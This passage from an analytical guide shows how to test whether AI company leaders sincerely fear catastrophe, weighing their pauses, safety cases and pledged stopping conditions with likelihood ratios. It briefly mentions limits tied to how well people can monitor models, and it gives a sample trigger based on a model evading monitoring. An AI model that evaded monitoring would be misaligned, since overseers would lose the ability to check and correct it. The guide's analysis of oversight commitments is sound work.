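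Altman's recent statements are forceful but vague. In September 2026 he wrote that every frontier lab must give the public confidence that it will act responsibly, and that "there is no reason any of us should come to work if we cannot." The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he said in the same post that pacing doesn't mean stopping. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* describes the condition in the table, which he gave at the United Nations that month. That condition could become a real test, because OpenAI says it now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before major training runs. An analyst should ask whether a failed safety case has ever stopped a run.

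In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They would base these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that the conditions for passing the first limit would concern how well people can monitor the model. But outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity scores, which come from its internal code, and its chief scientist concedes that labs can't easily compare their scores, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

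OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it calls a "real competitive cost." This is better evidence than a promise, but the pause was temporary and followed a series of security incidents. An executive with no fear of extinction might have done the same after those incidents.

According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to the original Responsible Scaling Policy within months. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, and The Business Times reports that he called Amodei's pacing plan the right path. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack if it couldn't reduce the danger, with Meta as the judge. The framework didn't cover loss of control.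 xAI's August 2025 framework set the scores a model needs on certain tests to be released. Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk don't appear to have said publicly what would make them stop.

A useful condition might read: "If the evaluators we have named find before July 2027 that our newest model evades monitoring in more than one test in a thousand, we will not train a larger model until they report that we have fixed the problem." This specifies what would trigger the commitment, by what date, who would judge it, what the company would do, and when it could resume training larger models.

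### Two predictions for January 2027

Analysts can already write down predictions about two dated promises. Anthropic has said that it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. In its October roadmap, it also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

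Suppose a sincere leadership has a 30 percent chance of extending the delay and an insincere one has a 10 percent chance. An extension would triple the odds of sincerity. Starting on schedule would multiply them by only 0.78, which is too weak to prove that the delay was a stunt. Publishing the framework on time is likely under every explanation. A framework proposing a limit that would have slowed Anthropic's own work in 2026 would be more informative.

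### Common errors

An executive's silence about catastrophe should count as evidence of disbelief only when a worried person in his position would probably have spoken, for example when a legislator asks him directly. He may otherwise say nothing because nobody asked him, because he thinks probability estimates of catastrophe are meaningless, or because lawyers have told him to say little in public around a share offering.

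Analysts can also bias the score by choosing which acts to count after seeing them. If an honest executive makes ten decisions in a year, each with an independent 20 percent chance of looking bad, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will. A critic who is free to choose will therefore usually find something. In autumn 2026 a critic could have pointed to the models that Anthropic released in September and November. An admirer could have pointed to Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June, giving up what Amodei called "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." An analyst has to count both the releases and the delay.

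The most tempting error is to adopt a theory that no conduct could contradict. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June offer to slow down because it depended on rivals, and its November delay because Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Both criticisms are fair. But the blog also objects that the company's warnings coincide with its launches and fundraising, and says, "I cannot prove anyone timed them, and I do not need to." To support its theory, the blog needs to say what Anthropic would have done differently if its leaders were sincere. Admirers make the same error when they see every delay as caution, every release as a way to gain influence and every broken pledge as realism. If a theory fits every possible act equally well, each act has a likelihood ratio of 1 and none of them supports it.

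### A checklist

1. Record the executive's exact words, the question he was answering, the event he meant and any date he gave.
2. List the explanations, including mixtures, and give each a starting probability.
3. Before looking at the record, write down which acts will count and how likely each one is under each explanation. Include some that would count against the explanation you favor.
4. For each act, find out who made the decision, what they expected it to cost and what business benefit it brought.
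5. Set aside any act that is about equally likely under every explanation, starting with the fact that he is still building.
6. Group acts that came from one decision and count them once, however many documents mention them.
7. Look for acts that you predicted and that didn't happen.
8. Ask him what observation would make him stop, by when, who would judge it and who could change the condition. Check whether he has changed it before.
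9. Redo the calculation with a much lower and a much higher starting probability, and publish the whole range.
10. State what conduct would change your mind, and set a date to check for it.
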